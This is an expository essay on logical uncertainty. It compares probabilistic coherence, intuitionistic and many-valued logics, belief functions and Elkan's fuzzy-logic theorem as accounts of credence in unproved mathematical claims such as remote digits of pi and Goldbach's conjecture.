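# Intuitionistic logic, many-valued logic and logical induction as accounts of belief in unproved mathematics

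## Uncertainty about mathematics that has not been proved

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a person already accepts. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, also describe it as uncertainty about computations. Removing it takes only more thinking or calculating, whereas removing uncertainty about the weather takes further observation of the world. Mathematicians routinely consider some conjectures likely and others doubtful, use these opinions to choose problems, and change their minds long before anyone has a proof. Probability theory, the usual mathematics of uncertainty, does not allow for logical uncertainty in its standard form, and logicians and computer scientists have proposed several ways to account for it.

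Most people would say there is about a one in ten chance that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that this answer is odd. Nobody has proved that π is normal in base 10 (roughly, that every digit and every block of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence), so the answer does not rest on a theorem. The digit is not random either, since a long enough calculation would produce it, but nobody has the computing power to finish that calculation. Number theorists reason in the same way about primes. Before testing a large number N for divisibility, they can reasonably estimate the chance that it is prime as 1/ln N, which is about one in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

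A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. One can read it as a price, so that someone with credence 0.1 in a claim regards 10 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.

### Why the axioms force 0 or 1

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof. The most important theory for what follows is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication.

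Yuan gives three probability axioms for sentences. A trivially true sentence, such as "0 = 0", has credence 1. Equivalent sentences have equal credence. For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Let D be the sentence "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7", and consider a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

1. A finite calculation yields the digit, and each step of the calculation corresponds to some lines of a proof in Peano arithmetic. So there is a proof of D or a proof of not-D, though nobody has seen either.
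2. Suppose the digit is 7. Then D is a theorem, and so is "0 = 0". Given the axioms, any two theorems are equivalent, since each holds whenever the other does.
3. Equivalent sentences have equal credence, so P(D) = P(0 = 0) = 1.
4. Suppose instead that the digit is not 7. The same reasoning gives P(not D) = 1. Putting "0 = 0" for A and D for B in the third axiom gives P(D) + P(not D) = 1, and so P(D) = 0.

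A perfect Bayesian must be certain of every sentence that its axioms prove, and certain that every sentence they refute is false, however long the proof. This requirement is called logical omniscience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A statement is always at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. This rule doesn't help a reasoner who cannot calculate the digit, because applying it requires knowing whether the digit is a 7.

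A reasoner cannot simply assign credence 0.1 and leave the rest of the theory unchanged, as Bloom and Demski show with a bet on whether the same digit is odd. Suppose "odd" and "even" each have credence 0.5. One of the two is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical claim implies everything, including that the bettor will win $1 billion. Credence in winning the billion must therefore be at least 0.5, which makes the bet worth at least $500 million. Anyone who wants intermediate credences therefore has to decide which implications already constrain a reasoner.

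### Early statements of the problem

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a weaker form of coherence that limited reasoners could meet. Coherence is the requirement behind sure-loss arguments for the probability axioms. Good later used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that changes through thinking alone, without new observations. In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage noted that, to obey the theory, a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

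The philosopher Ian Hacking answered in the same year with what he called a slightly more realistic personal probability, in which an implication constrains a person's credences only once that person knows of it. This seems right but incomplete. It removes the absurdity about the digit, but, as Garrabrant and colleagues object, it leaves open what credences to hold before the implication is proved, which is when they are needed. Haim Gaifman, whose formal definition of coherence from the 1960s entails omniscience, revised the theory in 2004 to account for limited resources, so that credences in arithmetical sentences would have to respect only the deductions a reasoner can carry out.

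### Three claims: D, G and C

D is a decidable claim, one that a finite computation settles, however long it takes. Two further claims go beyond that.

G is Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite search can settle the question for any single even number, so a computer could in principle find a counterexample if G is false, but no amount of searching would prove G true. *An intermediate conjecture between Goldbach and Dubner* (2026) cites a computer verification of G up to 4·10^18.

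G remains open, though number theorists have lowered the bound on how many exceptions it could have. Pintz and Althöfer (2026), in *The Goldbach exceptional set*, showed that the number of exceptions up to X grows no faster than about X^(7/12). Li and Liu soon lowered the exponent to 1/2, as Althöfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *The exceptional set of Goldbach numbers among polynomial values*. Hardy and Littlewood showed in 1924 that the same exponent follows from the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a strong statement about how evenly the primes are spread. Levent Alpöge has since proved that hypothesis with an AI model in the proof-checking language Lean, as Tao (2026) records in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. An exponent of 1/2 still allows something like 10^50 exceptions below 10^100, although nobody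 has found one.

C is the claim "Peano arithmetic is consistent", meaning that no proof in Peano arithmetic ends in "0 = 1". Because one can code proofs as numbers, C can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, which says that no number codes a proof of "0 = 1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove C. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, derives from Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem says that Peano arithmetic proves a sentence A whenever it proves "if A is provable, then A". When A is "0 = 1", the sentence "if A is provable, then A" amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable, which is C. So if Peano arithmetic proved C, it would also prove 0 = 1.

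The standard axioms allow any credence in C, because neither C nor its negation is a theorem (assuming that what Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true). Yuan describes this doubt about C as doubt about which of the many structures satisfying the Peano axioms is the true system of natural numbers; learning C rules out some of those structures. The standard axioms require credence 1 in G if Peano arithmetic proves it and 0 if Peano arithmetic refutes it. If it does neither, they allow any credence in G, even though G is then true, since a counterexample would supply a refutation. The axioms therefore allow doubt about C, which few mathematicians seriously doubt, but forbid doubt about D, where doubt is the only sensible attitude.

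### Two hypotheses that failed

A good deal of work relies, sometimes heavily, on credences in unproved claims. A recent example comes from fine-grained complexity, the field of computer science that studies the exact exponents of running times. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether some three of n given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points, and the textbook method takes about n³. Decades of effort had improved on these times only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n. Researchers therefore adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm for 3SUM has an exponent below 2 and that none for shortest paths has an exponent below 3.

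They then built on the two hypotheses using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a way to turn a fast algorithm for B into a fast algorithm for A, so if A has no fast algorithm, neither does B. Someone who knows the reduction must therefore be at least as confident that B is hard as that A is hard. Through reductions, the hypotheses came to support lower bounds in computational geometry, string matching, data structures and other areas, and people learned which problems were not worth attacking directly.

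*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. On a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent smaller than n², and the hidden constants are enormous. Even this small saving refutes the hypotheses, because each was a claim about all algorithms and a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

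The reductions immediately gave faster algorithms for problems equivalent to 3SUM or to shortest paths. For problems that researchers had only shown to be at least as hard as these, the reductions give no new algorithm, but they also no longer give a reason to think that none exists. It is now an open question whether three collinear points among n points in the plane can be found by an algorithm whose running time has an exponent below 2. Some algorithms for updating the inverse of a changing matrix had looked optimal when queries must be fast, but no believable lower bound now supports this.

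Both problems reduce to determining, for every edge in a sparse graph, whether it lies in a triangle. Many people regarded this third problem as among the most reliably hard in the field, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that "the evidence seemed good". Even the fastest matrix multiplication anyone could hope for would only have matched the conjectured limit. But there were also signs that 3SUM might be easier than conjectured. It can be solved with about n log² n comparisons between sums of a few inputs, if all other work is ignored, and someone with the right certificate can verify either a yes or a no answer in about n^1.5 steps. Nobody knows of comparable shortcuts for the satisfiability problem behind the field's other main hypothesis, which still stands. It is reasonable to ask how far these signs should have lowered anyone's credence in the 3SUM hypothesis, but we cannot answer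 this question with standard probability theory, because it gives a refutable hypothesis credence 0 from the start.

The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, turned out to be true. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Alpöge's proof in November 2026 established the conclusions of all these results at once. In both cases, a community had built for years on an unproved claim that nearly all its members believed.

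### Five tests

An account of credence in unproved mathematics should pass five tests.

1. It allows credences strictly between 0 and 1 in D. Doubt about C is not enough, since the standard axioms already permit that.

2. It learns from proofs, and also from evidence short of proof. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of G, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026): every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Call this L. Since G implies L, Bayes' theorem gives P(G given L) = P(G)/P(L), and someone who began with 0.90 in G and 0.96 in L should move to about 0.94 in G. On the standard axioms L had credence 1 all along, and its proof changes nothing. Other evidence is looser. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield recalls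 George Pólya's rule that a claim becomes more likely when an analogous one turns out true. Corfield also quotes the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture: experts came to believe it after William Thurston subsumed it under a broader conjecture and found independent evidence for that one.

3. It connects claims whose relation the reasoner has seen. Anyone who knows that 7 is odd should be at least as confident that the digit is odd as that it is 7, and anyone who has followed a reduction from 3SUM should revise when 3SUM falls. Without this requirement the first test is trivial, because a reasoner could pass it by picking numbers at random.

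4. Its cost is stated. "Compute the digit, then bet" is a flawless policy that nobody can carry out. Garrabrant and colleagues, who list twelve desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty, ask first that the method be computable, which is a much weaker demand: the calculation of the 10^100th digit is computable as well.

5. It leaves something that a second party, human or machine, can check. A proof does this. Alpöge's ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day, Yates reports, the organisations responsible for Lean had announced that it passed their checks. Nobody had to trust Alpöge or the model. A credence of 0.9 in G comes with no such object, and none of the twelve desiderata asks for one.

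## Coherent credences relative to a logic

The usual defence of the probability axioms is an argument about betting, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti began to work out in the late 1920s. It seems to show that anyone with credence 0.1 in D accepts bets that lose money whatever happens. The argument uses logic only to list the ways in which a set of bets can turn out. Most proposals to change the logic amount to changing this list.

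### De Finetti's bookmaker

*Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2015) describes de Finetti's set-up as a game between a bookmaker and a gambler. The bookmaker publishes a book, which gives a price between 0 and 1 for each of finitely many sentences A₁, …, Aₖ. The gambler then chooses a stake for each sentence. With a stake s on a sentence whose price is b, the gambler pays s·b up front and receives s if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The gambler can sell instead of buying by choosing a negative stake, so the bookmaker has no reason to inflate or deflate a price.

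Each allowed way of making the sentences true or false is a valuation v, with v(A) = 1 if A is true and v(A) = 0 if it is false. Under v the bookmaker ends up with

s₁(b₁ − v(A₁)) + … + sₖ(bₖ − v(Aₖ)).

If the gambler can choose stakes that make this sum negative under every valuation, the bookmaker faces a sure loss and the book is incoherent. De Finetti proved that a book is coherent exactly when some probability function agrees with all its prices.

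De Finetti took for granted that the valuations are those of classical logic. According to Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, he had no alternative at first, and when he later heard of the Polish school's many-valued logics, he saw them as competitors to probability rather than to the classical logic underneath it.

### Paris's theorem

Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, dropped the assumption that valuations are classical. For any set of valuations, whichever logic supplies it, a book is coherent exactly when the price of each sentence is a weighted average of its values under those valuations, with the same weights used for every sentence. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and each can be read as the probability that its valuation is the actual one.

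If the prices are such an average, then the bookmaker's balance, averaged over the valuations with the same weights, is exactly 0 whatever the stakes, so it cannot be negative under every valuation. The converse has a geometric proof. The book and each valuation can be treated as points with k coordinates, and the weighted averages of the valuations form a solid figure that contains every valuation. If the book lies outside this figure, let q be the point of the figure nearest to the book, and let the gambler's stake on each sentence be q's coordinate minus the bookmaker's price. Measured from the book in the direction of q, every valuation is at least as far away as q, so the bookmaker always loses at least the square of the distance from the book to q.

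Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket on A for 0.3 and a ticket on not-A for 0.2. In classical logic exactly one ticket pays 1 and the other pays nothing, so the valuations for the pair are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinates of any weighted average of these valuations add up to 1, but the prices add up to 0.5. A gambler who buys both tickets spends 0.5 and collects 1, so the bookmaker is certain to lose 0.5.

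If the logic also allows a valuation (0, 0), under which neither ticket ever pays, the same prices become coherent, because (0.3, 0.2) = 0.3·(1, 0) + 0.2·(0, 1) + 0.5·(0, 0). A gambler who buys both tickets loses 0.5 if neither pays, and no other choice of stakes guarantees a profit. Prices of 0.7 and 0.5 would still be incoherent, because the gambler could sell both tickets for 1.2 and never pay out more than 1. Intuitionistic logic is a natural setting for the valuation (0, 0), since a claim may never be proved or refuted, and the philosopher Brian Weatherson has proved a betting theorem for that logic.

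We can use Paris's theorem to compare most of the rival accounts by which valuations they allow and what each ticket pays under them. If one logic allows every valuation that another does, every book that is coherent in the second is also coherent in the first. In particular, a logic that keeps all the classical valuations and adds more cannot expose a classically coherent bookmaker to a sure loss, though it may make other books coherent.

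We still have to decide what a ticket pays when a sentence is neither plainly true nor plainly false. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, compares three logics that share a set of truth tables with a third status, "other", besides true and false. If A has this status, so do not-A and "A or not A". A ticket on such a sentence pays nothing in Kleene's logic, in full in Graham Priest's logic of paradox, and half in what Williams calls symmetric logic. Paying half does not make the prices 0.3 and 0.2 coherent, because (½, ½) lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Łukasiewicz's logic, in which a ticket pays the sentence's degree of truth, does not make them coherent either.

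Some accounts cannot be placed on the scale. Tim Maudlin uses Kleene's logic to deal with the semantic paradoxes but denies that the third status gives any guidance about what to believe. A ticket on a sentence with that status then has no definite value, so one cannot calculate the average. Hartry Field treats the three statuses only as a device for defining what follows from what, which also leaves open what a ticket should pay.

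### Bets that only information can settle

The economist Jean-Yves Jaffray kept classical logic and changed when tickets pay. The two players eventually learn a consistent sentence e, which may not settle whether other sentences are true. A ticket on A pays 1 if A follows from e by classical logic and 0 otherwise. If neither A nor not-A follows from e, the tickets on A and on not-A both pay 0. A ticket on "A or not A" always pays 1, since that sentence follows from any e.

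Jaffray proved that a book is coherent under this rule exactly when it extends to a belief function, as Flaminio and colleagues explain. To build a belief function, list the possibilities and distribute a total weight of 1 over non-empty sets of them. The weight m(B) goes to evidence that narrows the possibilities down to the set B and no further. The belief in A is then the total weight of the evidence that guarantees A:

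Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A.

Hosni and Landes motivate the construction with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. The construction puts weight 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {blue, green}. Belief in blue and belief in green are then both 0, but belief in "blue or green" is 2/3. A probability function would have to divide the 2/3 between the two colours, although the information doesn't favour any particular division. Belief functions need only satisfy an inequality instead of the addition rule: Bel(A or B) is at least Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B), with similar inequalities for longer disjunctions.

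The prices 0.3 and 0.2 are coherent here too, with the remaining weight of 0.5 on evidence that leaves A open. But under Jaffray's rule, the only coherent price for a ticket on "A or not A" is 1. In intuitionistic logic, a disjunction pays only if one of its parts does, so the price must be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A bookmaker who used either price under the other rule would be certain to lose 0.5.

| Rule for settling bets | Possible payments on A, not-A and "A or not A" | Prices 0.3 for A and 0.2 for not-A | Coherent price of "A or not A" |
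|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) | sure loss of 0.5 | 1 |
| Kleene or intuitionistic | the classical ones and (0, 0, 0) | coherent | the sum of the other two prices |
| Jaffray | the classical ones and (0, 0, 1) | coherent | 1 |
| Logic of paradox | the classical ones and (1, 1, 1) | sure loss of at least 0.5 | 1 |
| Symmetric | the classical ones and (½, ½, ½) | sure loss of 0.5 | between ½ and 1 |

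The information e need not obey classical logic. In *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, Bradley (2017) proved that the same construction gives belief functions over other logics, provided the language contains only finitely many non-equivalent sentences. In intuitionistic logic, a single sentence letter generates infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, so the proof covers only finite fragments of it.

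Jaffray's rule does not help with D, although it looks well suited to unproved mathematics, where most tickets go unpaid for a long time. A ticket pays as soon as its sentence follows from what the players have learned, whether or not anyone has derived it. Once they know the axioms needed to calculate π, either the ticket on D or the ticket on not-D pays, so the only coherent price for D is 0 or 1.

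### Accuracy in place of betting

Not everyone accepts that a willingness to take bad bets is a fault in someone's beliefs. The philosopher James Joyce therefore based his argument for the probability axioms on accuracy instead, and Williams's *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) extends the argument to non-classical logics. One common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between a person's credences and the values that an omniscient person would assign. If the credences are not a weighted average of the allowed valuations, then some other set of credences is more accurate under every allowed valuation.

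When inaccuracy is measured by squared differences, the proof uses the same nearest point q as the betting argument. In the example, q is (0.55, 0.45). If A is true, the credences 0.3 and 0.2 have inaccuracy 0.53, and q has 0.405. If not-A is true, they have 0.73 and q has 0.605. Since q is more accurate in both cases, the credences 0.3 and 0.2 are unacceptable in classical logic. Under the valuation (0, 0), their inaccuracy is only 0.13, against 0.505 for q, so they are acceptable in a logic that allows this valuation.

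The result depends on how one measures accuracy. For logics in which every value is 0 or 1, Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, makes weaker assumptions about the measure and reaches the weaker conclusion that a fixed rescaling must turn the reasoner's credences into a non-classical probability function. The credences themselves need not be probabilities, but the logic still constrains them, so relying on accuracy arguments instead of betting arguments does not ease the problem of unproved theorems.

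### What changing the logic leaves in place

Weighted averages can be hard to survey, and it helps to have axioms for them. Suppose that every ticket pays 0 or 1, that a conjunction pays exactly when both parts do, and that a disjunction fails to pay exactly when both parts fail. Say that B follows from A when no allowed valuation gives B a lower value than A. Paris showed that the coherent credences are then exactly those that satisfy three conditions:

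- theorems of the logic have credence 1, and sentences from which everything follows have credence 0;
- if B follows from A, credence in B is at least as high as credence in A;
- P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B).

Classical logic, Kleene's logic, the logic of paradox and suitable formulations of intuitionistic logic all meet the requirements. The conditions have the same form in each case, and only the consequence relation differs. This leads directly to the main objection to escaping logical omniscience by changing the logic.

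1. A rational reasoner's credences are coherent, so no choice of stakes makes them lose under every valuation that the logic allows.
2. Coherent credences are weighted averages of those valuations, by Paris's theorem.
3. If B follows from A in the logic, every allowed valuation gives B at least the value it gives A. Every theorem has value 1 in all of them.
4. An average of numbers that are all at least as large as their counterparts is itself at least as large, and an average of 1s is 1.
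5. Therefore the reasoner is at least as confident of B as of A whenever B follows from A, and is certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof.

Paris worked with propositional logics, which deal with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". But steps 2 and 4 do not depend on what the sentences are about, so the argument carries over to arithmetic once we restrict the valuations to those that respect what the axioms prove. A reasoner who adopts Heyting arithmetic need not be certain of "G or not G", unless Heyting arithmetic settles G. But calculating a digit of π is constructive, so Heyting arithmetic proves or refutes D just as Peano arithmetic does. The reasoner must still be omniscient about what follows from the axioms, now by intuitionistic rather than classical logic, so credence in D must be 0 or 1, as before.

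Step 2 is a theorem and step 4 is arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the other two premises. One option is to choose a consequence relation simple enough that a reasoner could feasibly be omniscient about it. We could, for instance, let the valuations respect only "and", "or" and "not", and treat each sentence with a quantifier ("every", "some") as an unanalysed letter; these are the propositionally consistent worlds that logical induction uses. We can then use a truth table to check whether a finite book is coherent, though the table doubles in size with each new letter. But this approach loses most of the links between mathematical claims. A reasoner could coherently have credence 0.9 in G and 0.1 in "100 is the sum of two primes".

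The other option is to give up the first premise. Suppose the digit is not a 7 and a bookmaker prices D at 0.1. The gambler should sell the ticket and keep the 10 cents, and the bookmaker's loss is "sure" in the sense that no valuation avoids it. But a gambler who cannot calculate the digit does not know whether to buy or sell. It is far from obvious that a reasoner should worry about a bet that nobody can choose. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument, although an account that drops coherence needs another standard for telling good credences from arbitrary ones.

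### No algorithm assigns coherent credences to all of arithmetic

The only obstacle for D is the amount of computation required. Arithmetic as a whole faces a worse obstacle, because no computable assignment of credences gives 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes.

This is because these two sets of sentences are recursively inseparable. Two sets with no member in common are recursively inseparable if no algorithm that always halts answers "yes" for every member of one and "no" for every member of the other. The algorithm may give any answer for anything outside both sets, so it would not even have to identify which sentences are undecidable.

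A computable assignment of the forbidden kind would yield such an algorithm. Given a sentence, the algorithm computes its credence to within 1/4, then outputs "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It therefore outputs "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. To show that no algorithm can do this, suppose that one does, and call it S.

1. For each program e, let H(e) be the arithmetical sentence "program e, run on its own code, halts with the output 'no'".
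2. If e really does halt on its own code with the output "no", Peano arithmetic proves H(e), because one can write out the finished run and check it line by line.
3. If e halts on its own code with the output "yes", Peano arithmetic refutes H(e), because it proves that a program has only one run on a given input.
4. Let d be the program that takes the code of any program e, writes down H(e), runs S on it and outputs S's answer. Since S always halts, so does d.
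5. Run d on its own code. If the output is "no", then H(d) is a theorem by step 2, so S answers "yes" to it. But d outputs whatever S answers, so the output is "yes", a contradiction.
6. If the output is "yes", then Peano arithmetic refutes H(d) by step 3, so S answers "no" to it and the output is "no", again a contradiction.

So S does not exist. The proof does not assume C. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, every sentence would be both provable and refutable, and no assignment, computable or not, could give a sentence both 1 and 0.

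The proof also covers Heyting arithmetic. Only steps 2 and 3 use the theory, and neither needs excluded middle as a general principle. Checking a finished run is a finite calculation with particular numbers. A run's uniqueness follows by induction on its steps, and Heyting arithmetic has the same induction axioms as Peano arithmetic. Heyting arithmetic can always decide whether two given numbers are equal. The intuitionistic version is the stronger result because Peano arithmetic proves everything that Heyting arithmetic does, so any algorithm that separated the larger classical sets would also separate the smaller intuitionistic ones.

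The same argument shows that no computable assignment can put every theorem above 2/3 and every refutable sentence below 1/3, even though this asks for less than certainty. Any computable assignment must break this rule for infinitely many sentences, because a lookup table could correct a finite number of mistakes.

A gambler who has found a sure loss for the bookmaker can prove it to a third party by giving the stakes and proofs that rule out every outcome in which the bookmaker avoids a loss. Coherence has no such certificate in general. A book with the single price 1 for A is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic exactly when Peano arithmetic does not refute A, and no procedure can confirm this for every A where it is true. Even when A is "0 = 0", the book's coherence is equivalent to C, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent.

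An account for bounded reasoners therefore has to give something up. It can keep full coherence and give up computability, which makes it an ideal that nobody can follow. It can cover only decidable claims and have the reasoner compute each one before betting, but then it assigns no credence to G or C and doesn't help with D. Or it can weaken the consequence relation and lose many of the links between claims.

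An account of belief in unproved mathematics can instead let credences change as proofs come in. An algorithm can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic, so a reasoner can move each credence to 1 or 0 when a proof or refutation appears, without ever having a complete set of coherent credences. On any given day, a gambler who knows more theorems than the reasoner can still make a certain profit by betting against the reasoner. Such an account therefore has to specify which gamblers the reasoner must withstand and how much the reasoner may lose to them.

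## Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

A reasoner who wants to keep coherence could deny that D is simply true or false. In a many-valued logic, a sentence can have a truth value between 0 and 1, so if D had the value 0.1, a credence of 0.1 in D would be correct. Such credences would also be easy to compute, because these logics calculate the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. But credences do not combine this way, and the sentences of arithmetic have no intermediate values. Many-valued logic is still useful alongside probability, mainly when a claim is vague or sources conflict.

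### Kleene's and Łukasiewicz's logics

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published the first explicit many-valued system, with three values, in 1920. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, he doubted that statements about an open future must already be true or false. He later allowed every number from 0 to 1 as a value. The American logician Stephen Kleene used a third value for computations that may run forever without returning an answer. We can compare the two logics side by side if we write the third value as ½ and the values of A and B as a and b.

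| Sentence | Kleene (values 0, ½, 1) | Łukasiewicz (all values from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| A and B | min(a, b) | min(a, b) |
| A or B | max(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| if A then B | max(1 − a, b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| A strong-and B | none | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A strong-or B | none | min(1, a + b) |

The two logics differ most in their conditionals. When A has the value ½, "if A then A" has the value ½ in Kleene's logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz's. Kleene's logic has no logical truths, as *Many-Valued Logics* notes, because a sentence has the value ½ whenever all its sentence letters do. The demand for certainty about logical truths therefore has nothing to apply to. The other half of logical omniscience still requires credence in B to be at least as high as credence in A whenever B follows from A.

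Both logics are truth-functional, meaning that the truth values of a statement's parts determine the truth value of the whole statement. Fuzzy logic, a family of many-valued logics that grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on fuzzy sets, is also truth-functional. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, in *Fuzzy Logic*, describe the subject of fuzzy logic as reasoning with vague statements such as "Petr is young".

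### Why credences are not truth-functional

Suppose some function F gave the credence in every conjunction from the credences in its two parts. Hosni and Landes refute this with a claim A that has credence ½, so that not-A has credence ½ as well. Then

P(A and A) = F(½, ½) = P(A and not A).

But "A and A" is just A, with credence ½, and "A and not A" is a contradiction, with credence 0.

The argument doesn't depend on the number ½. Let E be the sentence "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is an 8", and give D and E credence 0.1 each. F(0.1, 0.1) would have to be 0.1 for "D and D" and 0 for "D and E". Neither of the two kinds of "and" in Łukasiewicz's logic gets both cases right, since the ordinary "and" gives 0.1 both times and the strong "and" gives 0 both times.

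The two kinds of "and" do have a meaning for credences. If P(A) = x and P(B) = y, the probability axioms imply only that

max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(x, y).

The lower bound is the formula for strong-and, and the upper bound, the minimum of the two credences, is the formula for the ordinary "and". The upper bound is correct when one claim implies the other. Goldbach's conjecture G implies its weaker relative L, so someone with credence 0.90 in G and 0.96 in L should have credence 0.90 in "G and L". Always taking the minimum would treat every two conjectures as though one implied the other. The lower bound is correct when the claims overlap as little as their credences permit, as D and E do. Where a pair falls between the bounds depends on how the claims are related, and such relations are most of what a mathematician knows about an open problem.

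F still fails under a different logic. By Paris's theorem, coherent credences in any logic are weighted averages of that logic's valuations, and an average of minimums generally differs from the minimum of the averages. Take two valuations with weight ½ each. If A and B are both true in one and both false in the other, then A, B and "A and B" all have credence ½. If only A is true in one and only B in the other, then A and B still have credence ½, but "A and B" has credence 0. Every logic that keeps the classical valuations allows both sets of credences.

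### "Undecided" as a truth value

If we call D "undecided", Kleene's third value, until somebody computes the digit, some sentences that are already certain to be true or false also come out undecided. Not-D is undecided, and so are "D or not D" and "D and not D". But the calculation must end in exactly one digit, so everyone, including intuitionists, can already be certain that "D or not D" is true and "D and not D" is false. The disjunction of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" also comes out undecided, although it is certain to be true for the same reason.

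Let C be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Calling C "undecided" could mean that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes it. If everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true, both C and not-C are undecided in this sense. Yet Peano arithmetic proves "C or not C" and refutes "C and not C". Heyting arithmetic does better with the disjunction. It proves "A or B" only when it proves A or proves B, so it does not prove "C or not C". But Heyting arithmetic still refutes "C and not C" without refuting either part.

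In both cases the third value describes what someone knows or what a theory proves, and neither knowledge nor provability is truth-functional. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces the long controversy over many-valued logic in artificial intelligence to this confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth. *Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction* extends the criticism to other systems with a truth value for ignorance or conflict. Jaffray's rule for settling bets avoids the mistake because it always pays on "D or not D".

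### Elkan's theorem and the replies

The computer scientist Charles Elkan turned the difficulty into a theorem about fuzzy logic, which appeared with more than a dozen replies in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994). Elkan took the rules for "and", "or" and "not" from the table and added a fourth rule: logically equivalent sentences have the same degree of truth. There are many ways to write the classical conditional "if A then B", and Elkan used two of them:

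- "not (A and not B)", with degree max(1 − a, b);
- "B or (not A and not B)", with degree max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)).

If these two are equivalent for all A and B, then any two sentences have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1. Here is a slightly shortened proof.

1. Suppose a < b < 1 − a. Then "not (A and not B)" has degree 1 − a. The other sentence has degree max(b, 1 − b), which is smaller. So the fourth rule excludes a < b < 1 − a.
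2. Suppose a lies closer than b to an end of the scale, 0 or 1. If a is above ½, use not-A in place of A, so that the nearer end is 0. Then a < b < 1 − a, which step 1 excludes.
3. Exchange A and B. By the same reasoning, b cannot lie closer to an end than a does.
4. So a and b are equally far from the ends, and b = a or b = 1 − a.

Let A be "0 = 0", which has degree 1. Every other sentence, including D, must then have degree 0 or 1. The probability axioms also require equal values for equivalent sentences, so they force credence 0 or 1 in D.

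Elkan argued that intuitionistic logic does not prevent the collapse, even though it does not assume excluded middle. Kurt Gödel found a translation that turns classically equivalent sentences into intuitionistically equivalent ones, and the rules for "and", "or" and "not" give every sentence the same degree as its translation. The proof therefore still works when applied to the translations.

Fuzzy logicians accepted the mathematics, apart from some of its wording, but rejected the fourth rule. Dubois, Prade and Smets objected that no serious author had required classically equivalent sentences to have equal degrees. If A has degree 0 and B has degree ½, Elkan's two sentences have degrees 1 and ½. They differ because one of them contains a hidden "B or not B". Klir and Yuan defined two sentences as equivalent when they have the same degree under every assignment of degrees to their letters.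 Elkan's two sentences are not equivalent by that definition, so the logic does not collapse to two values. Elkan answered that people who write and simplify rules for a computer use such equivalences without noticing, and that anyone who gives up excluded middle must also give up many equivalences that do not resemble it.

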